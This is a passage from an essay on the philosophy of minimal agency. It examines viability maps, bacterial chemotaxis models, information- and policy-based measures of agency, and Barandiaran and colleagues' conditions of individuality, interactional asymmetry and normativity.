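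A norm can therefore be broken by degrees. One measure is the time left before the point of no return. A healthy system at $x = 2$ reaches that point after about 9.4 units of time if the food supply falls to 1.8, after 2.6 if it falls to 1, and after 1.4 if the food disappears. Another measure is the food supply the system needs to recover, which is above 2 when $x = 1$, above 2.05 when $x = 0.8$, and above 2.5 when $x = 0.5$.

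Barandiaran and Egbert use a more elaborate version of the second measure, which they call the *normative field*. For each precarious state, it gives the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region in time. The required increase is large when the cell has little material and little food, but a small increase is enough when it has plenty of material, because the cell can last until the food has built up.

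### What the map takes for granted

The terminal region depends on the limit on food. At $x = 0.4$, the system in the illustration would recover with a food supply of 3, but the limit was assumed to be 2.5. A limit set by the cell's membrane is better because it is a fact about the cell, but the equation for $A$ does not include it.

Both models also lack a moment of death. A dying system keeps losing a share of what remains, so its material never quite reaches zero. Somebody has to decide how little material is too little for a cell to exist. Barandiaran and Egbert leave a precise definition of the living region for later work, and suggest that experiments could set some limits, such as a heart rate of zero.

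In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) model death explicitly. Their constraints classify every state of an organism as alive or not. When the organism reaches the edge of the living states and is still moving outwards, the model removes it and only the environment remains. Dying is therefore a process that happens while the organism is alive, and death is the event that ends its life. They calculate which starting points lead to survival and which to each cause of death, and call the result a *viability portrait*. They do this for a network of reactions inside a cell, for a cell with the same chemistry that can also behave, and for two cells that affect each other.

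These portraits show what attractors alone would not: an organism heading for a healthy stable state may still die because its path crosses the boundary first. For example, a fever can kill someone before it would have subsided. But McShaffrey and Beer put the constraints in at the start, so their method calculates the consequences of a boundary without explaining why it is there. Barandiaran and Egbert's model does explain the line between recovery and decline, but it has no definite point of death.

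Neither kind of map shows that a system has norms. A campfire has a viable region, and also a point of no return at which the embers are too cool to light fresh wood, but graphing these would not persuade someone who doubts that a campfire can do anything wrong. Once a separate argument, such as the one from closure of constraints, has shown that a system has a standard of its own, the maps show how far the system is from meeting it.

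### Setting a norm and following it

Barandiaran and Egbert take a distinction from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that organisms establish norms as well as follow them. In their model, the metabolism establishes the norm, because its reaction rates determine which food levels are enough. To follow the norm, the cell must behave in ways whose effect on its situation correlates positively with the normative field, which here means bringing in more food when it needs more.

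The system in the illustration has no behaviour so far, so it can do nothing about the rises and falls in its food supply. But the norm already applies to it. At $x = 1$, the system needs a supply above 2, so 1.8 is too little.

Suppose that whenever $x$ starts to fall, the system begins to move towards richer food, so that $s$ rises by 0.1 per unit of time until it reaches 2.5. Starting from $x = 1$ and $s = 1.8$, the system shrinks to about $x = 0.9$, stops declining when $s$ is just over 2, and then recovers. If it moves only a tenth as fast, it follows the norm too slowly and passes the point of no return before $s$ reaches 1.9. If a fault makes it move away from food, it acts against the norm and dies sooner. The equation for $x$ and the amount of food the system needs are the same in all three cases.

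Barandiaran and Egbert simulated something similar with three cells that swim like *E. coli* and sense the food concentration with some random error. The cells started at different distances from a patch of food. One moved towards the food for much of the time but was too slow, and died. Another went the wrong way twice but recovered. Its two wrong turns are failures that it survived, which autopoiesis alone could not describe. The cell that died shows that following a norm does not guarantee survival.

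On this account, norms consist of facts about what would happen to the system under various conditions, and Barandiaran and Egbert conclude that it makes no sense to say that a norm causes behaviour. When Christensen and Hooker's phrase "normatively constrained" is applied to a simple cell, it must therefore mean that the cell's mechanisms, not the norm itself, keep its behaviour roughly within limits that its metabolism sets.

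In the simulated cells, however, the two match only by luck. The cells' swimming responds only to the food outside, not to the state of their metabolism. This works because more food is always better in the model. If a high concentration were poisonous, the cells would swim into it and die. Barandiaran and Egbert call such a system blind to its own norms and doubt that it is fully an agent. They also accept that the model leaves out other requirements, including the asymmetry between an agent and its surroundings. They suggest making behaviour depend on $A$ as well as $F$, which would let the process that sets the norm influence the process that follows it.

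### Bacteria that respond to their own metabolism

Biologists long thought that real bacteria were blind in this way. In the 1960s, Julius Adler found that some chemicals *E. coli* cannot use attract it, while others it readily consumes do not. He concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for swimming towards it.

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews later evidence that this account is incomplete. In the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant abolishes attraction to that chemical only. Even *E. coli* moves towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. One of Adler's examples is also disputed, because a later group saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which he had found no attraction.

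To see how much metabolism could do by itself, Egbert and his co-authors simulated bacteria without receptors. Each one contains a reaction that uses energy and raw material to make its own catalyst. The more catalyst a bacterium has, the more often it tumbles. A well-supplied bacterium therefore tumbles almost constantly and stays where it is, while a poorly supplied one runs and tumbles at random until it happens upon a better supply. The researchers spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square and ran six experiments.

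In the first experiment, the bacteria gathered around a source of energy and material. In the second, the researchers added a moderate amount of other usable resources everywhere. The bacteria largely ignored the richer source because they now had enough wherever they were. The third experiment had two sources in different corners, each feeding a different reaction. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that blocked one of the reactions. The bacteria stopped gathering at the source they could no longer use but kept gathering at the other. In the fourth, they moved away from a substance that interfered with their metabolism, although they had no detector for poisons. All four results resemble observations of real bacteria.

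The fifth experiment concerned a bacterium's past. A source on the right of the square was useful only to bacteria that had already picked up a certain compound on the left. The bacteria that came across the compound later gathered at the source, and the others did not. In the sixth experiment, energy increased along one side of the square and material along the other, with a patch of poison between. The researchers combined the final positions of 5,000 bacteria from 50 runs and found that the bacteria were densest where the combined conditions allowed the metabolism to work well, not where energy or material was most plentiful.

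A sugar receptor responds to sugar whether or not the sugar benefits the cell. These bacteria respond instead to a substance's effect on their metabolism, so they can respond appropriately to substances that neither they nor their ancestors have met. In *Behavioral metabolution* (2012), Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo describe this as an evaluation made on the spot, for example when a bacterium meets a compound that activates a new metabolic pathway. It is the behavioural counterpart of the finch whose longer beak is useful before selection has acted on it.

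The simulations show that such a mechanism could work, but Egbert and colleagues do not claim that any bacterium has exactly this one. The mechanism has weaknesses. In the second experiment, the simulated bacteria reproduce something that real bacteria do, but they also stay at a moderate supply when a richer one is available. And a response to metabolism comes only after the surroundings have affected metabolism, which may be too late if the poison is strong.

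Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two strategies in another simple model. Behaviour that responded only to the environment could not prolong survival in some situations, and behaviour that responded only to metabolism could not do so in others. A simple switch between them was enough to combine them effectively. This seems sensible for a real cell too, and there is evidence that *E. coli* has both kinds of mechanism.

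Egbert and his colleagues still built in the link between metabolism and swimming themselves. They could have made well-supplied bacteria run and starving ones tumble. The bacteria would then have left every good place they found, and nothing in the model would have corrected the mistake. A cell like this is sensitive to how well it is doing, but it cannot change its rule when the rule stops working, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, just as ordinary *E. coli* seems to.

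### How much survival depends on information

The maps require a different equation for each system. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert published a measure intended to apply to any physical system. They begin with information as correlation. A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall because knowing one helps predict the other, but most such information makes no difference to whether the tree lives. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information *semantic* if the system needs that information to continue existing.

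To find out how much it needs, they compare what actually happens with what would happen if its internal state no longer matched its surroundings. Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability that the system starts in state $x$ and its environment in state $y$. Replacing this with $p(x)\,p(y)$ keeps the same range of systems and the same range of environments but pairs them at random. Both versions then run forward under the same physical laws for a time $\tau$. If $V$ is the system's viability at the end, the value of its information is

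$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$

Suppose that food is equally likely to be in any corner of a square pond, and that a cell's internal state matches the correct corner. The cell has two bits of information about the food, one for north or south and one for east or west, and it survives by swimming to that corner. Scrambling both bits would send it to the right corner only a quarter of the time. Now suppose that the food drifts north and south along its bank, so the cell only has to reach the correct side, east or west. Scrambling both bits then reduces its chance of survival from 1 to 1/2, but scrambling only the north–south bit has no effect, so only the east–west bit is semantic.

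The example uses the chance of survival for simplicity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by low entropy, which means roughly that the system stays within a narrow range of states. Living things stay within that range through constant work, and after death their molecules spread into a far wider one. A rock also has low entropy for a very long time, but it would last just as long if its state were unrelated to its surroundings, so it has practically no semantic information.

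The measure also gives a reasonable result for the defective *E. coli* that swims away from sugar. The bacterium's internal state carries information about the gradient, but the bacterium would do better if someone scrambled that information and left it swimming at random, so $\Delta V$ is negative.

The modeller still has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, which starting conditions are typical, and how long to wait. If $\tau$ is very short, a cell with reserves survives the scrambling unharmed, and if it is very long, the cell is dead with or without the scrambling, so in either case its information appears worthless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could search for the choices that reveal the most semantic information and look for agents there. This would reduce the modeller's freedom but require a very large calculation. It would not justify using entropy,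 which is an imperfect stand-in for being alive because freezing a cell solid can lower its entropy and kill it.

### How much survival depends on action

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, put the emphasis on what a system does and not on what it knows. Let $V(x, E)$ measure how far a system in state $x$ and environment $E$ is from irreversible loss of its organisation. Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected viability over a period $T$ is

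$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \displaystyle\int_0^T V(x(t), E(t))\, dt \right]$

and they define agency as the sensitivity of this quantity to the policy:

$\mathcal{A} = \left| \dfrac{\partial J}{\partial \pi} \right|$

The more a system's survival depends on taking the right actions, the higher its agency.

This captures something important, but it makes agency depend oddly on circumstances. As far as swimming goes, a bacterium in well-stirred broth has almost no agency, because every place is as good as any other. It gains agency when food becomes patchy and loses it once it will die wherever it swims. One would normally say that its ability to act stays the same and only how much its actions matter changes.

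Another difficulty is that $\mathcal{A}$, as an absolute value, measures how much difference a change of policy would make, not how well the system behaves. A bacterium that reliably swims away from food can therefore score as highly as one that swims towards it. Perfect behaviour can even reduce the score. Suppose the policy has one adjustable setting, such as how long a bacterium delays its tumbles when the sugar is rising. At the best setting, $J$ is at a peak, so its slope is zero and so is the bacterium's agency. Describing the policy by the probability of each action may avoid this result, but then the amount of agency depends on how one describes the policy.

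The modeller also has to supply $V$ and $T$. Doubling the units of $V$ doubles the agency, so comparisons between a bacterium and a robot mean little without a common scale. In the illustrative equation, $V$ could be the distance of $x$ from its point of no return, which at least comes from the dynamics. But Solé and colleagues' formula allows any $V$, including one that depends on somebody else's wishes. If a householder will smash a thermostat when the pipes freeze, the thermostat's survival depends heavily on when it switches on the heater, so its agency is high even though the householder sets the standard it has to meet.

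Two other recent proposals use several measures instead of one. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) combines a *viability kernel* with a measure of how much a system can affect the world outside it through the actions its resources allow. The kernel is the set of states from which the system always has an available action that keeps it inside the set. If the system in the illustration could obtain any food supply up to 2.5, its kernel would be every state with $x$ at or above 0.5. The paper tests its measures in a small simulated world and warns that a badly specified model can make a system look like an agent when it is not one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes several measures, including one for skill acquisition, corrected for viability. It argues that a theory of agency would need such measures, but does not present them as validated tests and advises against combining them into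 a single score.

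## When is an interaction the system's own action?

A system can meet its norms without doing anything itself. When a mother cat pulls her newborn kitten close, the kitten stays warm enough to survive, but the mother has done the work. Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition of agency that separates such cases from those in which the system acts. They started from a description they hoped nobody would dispute, that an agent is a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in an environment, and drew three conditions from it. The system must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), it must be the source of what it does (interactional asymmetry), and it must act in relation to a norm of its own (normativity).

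They consider each condition necessary, and they consider the three together sufficient because they find it hard to imagine a system that meets all three and is not an agent. They base the third on the view that norms come from self-maintenance. Most of what they add concerns the other two.

### Individuality

To stop the regress of observers, the system has to draw its own boundary. Physical cohesion is not enough. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but somebody still has to decide whether a passing comet belongs to it. Barandiaran and colleagues think that robots are usually not individuals in their own right, because a casing holds the parts together and a designer judges whether the whole performs well. A cell's organisation, by contrast, produces the cell's boundary. It also determines what counts as the cell's environment, by determining which surrounding chemicals can affect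 the cell and which the cell needs.

*Defining Agency* contains no measure of individuality. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) tests one called integrated information, which is roughly how much the parts of a system determine together that they would not determine separately. Its model has two regions that influence each other, but only the "agent" region also has connections back to itself. Near the model's critical point, where small changes can spread through the whole system, the agent had more integrated information than the pair when the links between the regions were weak, and less when they were strong. If this measure set the boundary between an animal and its surroundings, an animal closely engaged with its surroundings might be harder to tell apart from them than a sluggish one.

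### Energy and influence

The equations that couple a system to its environment have the same form for both, so something has to be added to tell which of the two is acting. The same is true of a standard model in artificial intelligence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action from the history so far, and an environment as a rule that does the same for observations. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

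An obvious test of whether an interaction is a system's own action is whether the system supplies the energy for it, but this test fails for a gliding bird. It works for a bacterium, which uses its own energy to swim but not to drift in a current, and for a cell, which acts when it pumps ions out through its membrane but not when it bursts because water has flooded in. The wind supplies nearly all the energy for a gliding bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding towards a target is surely an action. The same example caused difficulties for the 1943 rule that purposeful behaviour must be active. One could reply that the bird powers its wing movements and that these cause the flight, but then "cause" no longer means supplying the energy, and one needs a different account of it.

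Another candidate is statistical influence. If changes in the system reliably precede and help predict changes in its surroundings, perhaps the system is the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the usual measures assume fairly steady statistics and only weak non-linearity, and many real interactions don't meet these assumptions. Their main objection uses the example of one person who dives off a cliff into the sea and another who falls off the same cliff. Except for a split second at the edge, gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, so the measurements will be almost identical. A large enough sample of dives and falls might reveal the difference, but a single dive is already an action.

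*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) takes a more recent statistical approach. It requires, among other things, that a system's state does not fully determine its action, and that the uncertainty in predicting forwards in time differs from the uncertainty in inferring backwards. A double pendulum, which swings chaotically but does not act, is a useful baseline because the difference between the two uncertainties stays close to zero. However, somebody must label a variable as the action before the test can be applied, and a diver in mid-air would presumably score much like someone who had fallen.

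*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) replaces correlations with interventions. An experimenter disturbs each side of the boundary and records how the other responds. This gives better evidence of causation, because two things can be correlated when neither affects the other. But the experimenter also chooses the boundary, the scale and how long to wait for a response, so the method takes individuality for granted.

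Biehl asks instead whether the surroundings settle what an entity does. An entity acts at a given moment if exactly the same surroundings could have gone with a different continuation. For an agent with states $M$ in an environment with states $E$, this implies

$H(M_{t+1} \mid E_t) > 0$

which means that someone who knows the present state of the environment remains uncertain about the agent's next state. The condition rules out things that their surroundings drive completely. It does not ensure that the agent's own present state has any effect on its next one, as Biehl notes, so a particle that jumps about at random could meet it.

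### Changing the terms of the coupling

Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a notion that they consider weaker than causation but less problematic, which is *modulation*. They add a third equation to the two that describe the coupling:

$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$

$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$

$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$

As before, $S$ and $E$ are the states of the system and its environment, and $Q$ contains the conditions that shape their interaction. The conditions in $Q$ that the system can change are called $p$, and $\Delta p$ is the change in them. $H_T$ is the rule by which the system's state produces this change over an interval $T$. The asymmetry comes from the third equation, which contains $S$ but not $E$, and from the lack of a matching equation in which the environment changes $p$.

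Before the dive, $p$ includes the diver's contact with the ground. Her leg muscles push for a fraction of a second and end the contact, after which the first two equations describe a body in free fall. The same push in the middle of a field would have produced only a hop, so an action's effect also depends on the rest of $Q$. If the edge of the cliff crumbles under someone, the contact also ends, but nothing in that person's state caused it. This also resolves the problem of the gliding bird, which acts by tilting a wing to change how the wind pushes it, even though the wind then moves it.

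For *E. coli*, we can let $p$ be the cell's heading, which determines how much sugar it will meet next. The heading stays roughly the same until the cell's internal chemistry makes the cell tumble, which gives $p$ a new value. The viscosity of the water also belongs to $Q$, but not to $p$, because the cell cannot change it.

A system must modulate its coupling with its environment systematically and repeatedly, but not constantly. In the extreme case, it may only be able to break the coupling off, as a snail does by withdrawing into its shell.

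### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five examples:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
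| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas in a container has no identity of its own, because only the container keeps it in one place. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane only because the concentrations on the two sides differ. This may benefit the cell, but the cell's organisation does not direct it. The kitten is like a patient during an operation, who benefits from what the surgeon does. A person with Parkinson's disease produces and powers the tremor, but no norm guides it.

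These verdicts apply to interactions, not whole systems. The same bacterium can belong in the second row for osmosis and in the last row for swimming. If the kitten crawls towards its mother, it becomes the source of the interaction and qualifies as an agent.

The column on norms seems to be based on two standards. The kitten gets a "yes" because the result satisfies its need for warmth, whoever brought that about, while the person with the tremor gets a "no" because no norm guides the movement. A tremor that happened to warm someone on a cold night would pass if only results mattered. If guidance were required, the kitten and the cell undergoing osmosis would fail this condition as well as the previous one. The choice of standard would change none of the five verdicts, except perhaps that of the warming tremor, but it matters when an action goes wrong.

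### The definition, clause by clause

A list of conditions does not explain how anything could come to meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore also give what they call a generative definition, which describes an organisation that would produce all three. In slightly simplified wording, a system $S$ is an agent for a particular coupling $C$ with an environment $E$ if and only if:

1. $S$ is an open autonomous system in $E$, meaning that
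   - (a) $S$ is a network of interdependent processes, each of which depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
   - (b) $E$ is the set of processes outside $S$ that can affect $S$ and that $S$ affects;
   - (c) $S$ depends on certain conditions, which $S$ specifies and which in turn depend on $E$.
2. $S$ modulates $C$ adaptively, meaning that
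   - (a) $S$ alters the constraints that determine how $S$ and $E$ interact;
   - (b) this change in $C$ contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make up $S$.

Clause 1(a) sets the condition of individuality. The reactions that build a cell's enzymes and membrane depend on one another, while the sunlight or sugar they use does not depend on the cell. Clause 1(b) would work better with "or" in place of "and". Taken literally, it excludes the sun from a plant's environment, because the plant has no appreciable effect on the sun. Clause 1(c) introduces norms. A cell's metabolism requires sugar, and the surroundings determine whether there is any. Clause 2(a) sets the condition of asymmetry, and 2(b) ties that asymmetry to the norms.

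Barandiaran and colleagues seem right to claim that none of these terms presupposes agency. Chemical reactions can depend on one another, enable one another and run down, and so can weather processes. Clauses 1(a) to 1(c) define "autonomous", which might otherwise have presupposed agency. A paraphrase can easily lose this advantage. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) reports a 2017 version of the three conditions and explains interactional asymmetry as the ability to initiate actions, which helps only readers who already know what an action is.

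The definition does less well at excluding things that are not agents or parts of agents. A beaver's pond depends on the beaver to maintain the dam, and the beaver depends on the pond for safety. By clause 1(a), the upkeep of the pond could then belong to the beaver. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether features of the environment that regularly depend on an agent are part of it, and they ask the same about tools.

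A burning candle is a harder case because, read literally, the definition makes it an agent. The processes that keep it burning depend on one another and stop without one another, as clause 1(a) requires. The flame also forms the cup that holds its fuel, altering a constraint on its own supply in a way that helps to maintain it. *A Matter of Time* similarly objects that persistence and a return to steady states are too permissive a standard, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can also show them. As a criticism of the 2009 definition, this is fair about the candle but not about thermostats, because a sensor and a switch can be stored apart for years without running down.

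### Can an action fail?

Suppose *E. coli* swims towards a chemical that binds to its receptors but that it cannot digest. It alters its coupling with the water by delaying its tumbles, exactly as it would if the chemical were sugar. But the change does nothing to maintain the cell, and may take it away from food. Under clause 2(b), the modulation is not adaptive, so the cell is not an agent for this coupling and its swimming does not count as even a failed action.

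This conflicts with Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition, under which an agent's regulation of its interactions can succeed or fail. If only helpful changes count as regulation, an agent cannot fail by doing the wrong thing. But a person who eats a poisonous mushroom has surely acted, and so has a cheetah whose prey escapes.

Some lucky accidents also satisfy clause 2. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body and alters how the hand interacts with whatever it touches. If the tremor happens to shake off a wasp that was about to sting, it protects the person and so meets both parts of the clause, although the table lists tremors as non-actions.

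One remedy is to define an agent by what it *can* do, as Barandiaran and colleagues do in the short version of their definition, where an agent is "capable of" adaptively regulating its coupling. A capacity can fail on a particular occasion, as a good archer sometimes misses. But the definition must then specify the conditions under which the capacity has to work. Suppose that the attractant comes with food nine times out of ten in the gut where the bacterium normally lives. Swimming towards it is a useful capacity there, but it never helps in a flask that contains the attractant and no food. If the relevant conditions are those in the gut, the definition seems to need the bacterium's history, which the organisational account was supposed to avoid. If they are those in the flask, the swimming again doesn't count as a failure.

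Barandiaran and Egbert later required that a cell's behaviour correlate positively with its needs. This improves on clause 2(b) because the correlation can hold even if the cell makes a few wrong turns. But the requirement has the same difficulty in the flask, where there is nothing useful for the behaviour to correlate with.

It seems more promising to ask whether the modulation depends on the need. A person shivers because her body is getting cold, and stops once it warms up. If the night is too cold, shivering may fail to warm her, but it is still a response to the cold. The tremor does not start because of the wasp or stop when the wasp has gone, so its success is an accident. This fits the last row of the table, where the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. When it reaches a useless attractant, the shortage that made it search continues, and the failure can affect what it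 does next.

But this remedy has a drawback. If a bacterium's receptors alone control how it swims, its behaviour does not depend on whether it is short of food. Under the remedy, swimming towards an attractant it cannot digest would still be bad for it, but would not count as a failed action. People who find it obvious that such a bacterium is looking for food will therefore reject the remedy. Others may accept it, because the cell would swim the same way whether it was starving or full.

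### Parameters, tides and reflexes

Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their equations often leave the modeller to decide whether a change counts as the modulation of a parameter or as an ordinary interaction between variables. For example, if we include the bacterium's heading in $S$, together with the cell's proteins and motors, nothing remains for the third equation to describe, and the other two equations treat cell and water alike.

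Barandiaran and colleagues answer that some constraints cannot be turned into variables in this way because they are non-holonomic, meaning that they cannot be reduced to an equation about where things are. A car, for instance, cannot slide sideways, but it can still manoeuvre into any parking space. Their example is the diver's relation to the edge of the cliff. This does not settle the matter, because physicists often model solid ground as a very stiff spring. The contact then becomes an ordinary force that depends on the diver's position, and the same equations hold before and after the jump.

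Even with the parameters fixed, the environment can modulate the coupling too. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by writing that the environment "typically" does not. But the tide covers and uncovers a limpet twice a day, which changes nearly everything about how the limpet interacts with its surroundings. The tide does this more systematically and repeatedly than most animals act. The difference is that the limpet clamps down when it might dry out, which helps keep it alive, while covering the limpet does nothing to maintain the tide. Asymmetry therefore seems insufficient to identify a system's own actions without normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues suspect the same, writing that further progress will probably require connecting the two conditions.

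Abel and colleagues would expect the modeller's choices to remain however one combines or separates the conditions.

Reflexes raise a further problem. When someone touches a hot stove, a signal travels through the spinal cord and the arm pulls back before she feels pain. The movement changes her coupling with the stove and protects her hand, so it meets clause 2. However, Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that the modulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a regulatory subsystem. They reason that a subsystem with a fixed norm, applied regardless of the state of the rest of the system, acts on the agent like an external constraint. They do not include this requirement in the clauses, and they list the status of reflexes among their open questions.

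The footnote matters for *E. coli*, because the proteins that link its receptors to its motors form a subsystem of this kind unless the metabolism influences them. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the subsystem as specialised but metabolically modulated, and do not specify how much influence is enough. Human reflexes are not completely independent of the rest of the body either, since people can make themselves hold on to a hot dish. The whole system seems to be involved to varying degrees, which would make agency a matter of degree too.

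### Minimal and adaptive agents

Some later work on biological autonomy deals with the simpler cases by recognising two kinds of agent. A *minimal* agent has a closed, self-maintaining organisation, and some of its parts have the function of managing its exchanges with the environment. An *adaptive* agent can also change how it manages these exchanges when conditions change. "Adaptive" is a confusing term here, because in the 2009 definition it means only that a modulation helps to maintain the system, which a minimal agent's activity does too.

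A hypothetical simple cell has a membrane that pumps out salt at a constant rate. In water of constant saltiness, it survives through its own activity and is a minimal agent. If the water becomes saltier, the cell dies because it cannot adjust the pump. *E. coli* can do more. It makes fewer flagella when glucose is plentiful and more when glucose runs low, so it changes its equipment for interacting as well as its movements. On this view, agency does not require intentions, and plants that bend towards light and white blood cells that chase bacteria are agents. An ecosystem might have a closed organisation without being an agent.

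Defenders of biological autonomy disagree about whether minimal agents are agents at all. Almost every living thing today is adaptive, so the question matters mostly for the origin of life, when minimal agents might have come first. Distinguishing minimal from adaptive agents also partly helps with the problem of failure, because an adaptive agent can respond to some of its failures by doing something else. But this does not explain why a minimal agent's unsuccessful activity should count as action.

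### The 2025 restatement

In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran keeps the three conditions but renames the second "causal asymmetry", a stronger term than the 2009 paper's "modulation", which was meant to avoid the problems of causation. He illustrates it with the difference between jumping and being pushed by the wind. He also attributes a genuine causal asymmetry to tornadoes, because of the destruction they cause, but denies that they are full agents. A tornado disappears when the weather changes because it lacks control over some of the conditions it depends on.

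His simplest candidate for an agent is a protocell, a hypothetical or laboratory-made forerunner of living cells. In his version, three substances, $A$, $B$ and $C$, form a loop:

$A \rightarrow B + W$

$B \rightarrow C + M$

$C + F \rightarrow 2A$

$F$ is food, $W$ is waste and $M$ is the material of the membrane that encloses the loop. Together, the three reactions use one molecule of food per turn of the loop and produce one extra $A$, one molecule of membrane and one of waste. The norms follow from how the parts depend on one another, and no law of nature guarantees that they will be met. $B$ has to produce $M$ fast enough to replace membrane that decays. The membrane has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough that the loop doesn't run down.

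Barandiaran proposes that the protocell's most basic action is controlling what passes through its membrane, although he thinks movement, such as swimming towards food, is easier to recognise as agency. This puts the protocell very close to the second row of the 2009 table. A cell whose membrane only lets things through is undergoing passive osmosis and does not act, whereas a cell is modulating its coupling if the state of its loop changes how easily food gets through. A protocell whose membrane merely grows as the loop runs seems to lie between the two, since growth changes the inflow of food whether or not the cell needs more.

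### Two levels of law

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want to explain how an act begins. They report that Simon McGregor, in 2016, criticised the three conditions as hard to formalise and preferred to interpret systems from outside, through Dennett's intentional stance. They think this approach gives up on explaining the mechanism. They also think that models in which agent and environment follow the same kind of law, and differ only in their labels, cannot explain what is special about agents.

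Their own model has two levels. The lower one contains continuous physical quantities $x$, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network. The higher one contains a sequence of symbols $c$ that specifies an equation the system should satisfy. In simplified form,

$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \varepsilon(c_t, x_t))$

$c_{T+1} = g(c_T)$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error, meaning how far the system is from satisfying the equation. Suppose that two networks carry out operations $X$ and $Y$, and that $c$ specifies $XY = YX$, so that the order of the operations should make no difference. The lower level adjusts the connections until the error disappears, and the system settles. When $c$ changes to a different equation, there is a new error and the system starts to move again. For Ohmura and colleagues, this change in $c$ initiates the act. It follows its own law, $g$, and plays the role of the "I".

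They claim that the model meets all three conditions because the "I" exists inside the system, the higher level sets the equation without the lower level's involvement, and the equation serves as a goal. They concede that it is not yet fully clear how the system could determine "meaningful" goals for itself. This is a large gap because a goal that makes no difference to the system is not a norm in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense. The model also starts from a system that already has a boundary.

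The independence of the two levels is also doubtful. In a computer, the symbols in $c$ exist as physical states of its memory, so a complete physical description would include them in $x$, and one set of laws would cover everything. Ohmura and colleagues accept that the model obeys physical law, so the separation seems to come from how they divide the variables, much as the separation of $p$ from $S$ did in 2009. Ordinary machines also nearly fit the model. A heating controller might keep two rooms equally warm by day, until a timer switches it to a rule that the bedroom should be warmer than the kitchen.

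Their solution may conflict with the condition it is meant to satisfy. The 2009 footnote excludes subsystems that regulate the agent without regard to its present state. A law for $c$ that does not depend on anything in $x$ seems to describe such a subsystem, because hunger or injury in the body could not by itself lead to a new goal.

### Closure over time

*A Matter of Time* keeps the link between agency and self-maintenance but adds time to it. A diagram of mutually dependent constraints shows them all at once, but in a cell they work, wear out and get replaced at different rates. The paper therefore gives each process in the diagram its own time lag. On this account, the cell has to keep achieving closure, and its present state affects whether it can continue to.

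The paper uses this to separate four properties that other accounts tend to merge. A system has *autonomy* if it regenerates its own constraints, and *goal-directedness* if its activity is biased towards keeping it viable. *Agency* begins when the system modulates its coupling with the environment in anticipation, and *open-endedness* is the ability to change its own possibilities and norms. A system can have some of these without the others. Viruses, for instance, cannot regenerate their own constraints outside a host, but can take part in agent-like processes inside one.

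Anticipation here means that present states and traces of the past influence what happens before a disturbance has taken full effect. This does not require a separate mechanism for making predictions. *E. coli* might qualify, because its memory of the last few seconds leads it to keep moving in a direction where conditions have been improving. The candle is easier to exclude, because its cup of wax does not prepare the flame for any coming change.

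This also suggests a better account of failed action, because an anticipation can be wrong. If the bacterium that swims towards the indigestible attractant is anticipating food, its swimming would be an action even though it finds no food and does nothing to maintain the cell. But one could equally describe the bacterium as anticipating more of the attractant, which it does find. Its receptors send the same signal to its motors under both descriptions, so the signal alone can't make this an anticipation of food.

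## Must the norms be about staying alive?

A bacterium that swims towards food helps to keep itself alive, but many animals act in ways that make their survival less likely. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter fresh water, swim upstream to spawn, and die soon afterwards. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually tears its own abdomen and dies. Young mammals chase and wrestle one another, which costs energy and sometimes injures them. Some people smoke or go on hunger strike.

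These all seem to be actions, and they can go wrong in ways unrelated to survival. A salmon stuck below a dam has failed at something, even though it would have died above the dam too. If survival is the salmon's only norm, it resembles the defective bacterium that swims away from food, because both swim toward their deaths.

Defenders of biological autonomy can respond by giving up the idea that every purpose rests on self-preservation. Or they can keep it and argue that every purposeful act ultimately helps sustain some self-maintaining system, which need not be the acting animal's body.

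If the norms need not be about self-maintenance, it becomes hard to say which outcomes are an agent's goals. Self-maintenance explained why the defective bacterium was failing rather than succeeding at some other goal. Without it, something else must explain why the salmon's goal is to reach its spawning ground and not to become exhausted and die, which it does more reliably. A history of natural selection could explain this, but then a lion that appeared by chance, with no such history, would have no goals.

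### Counting the lineage or the colony

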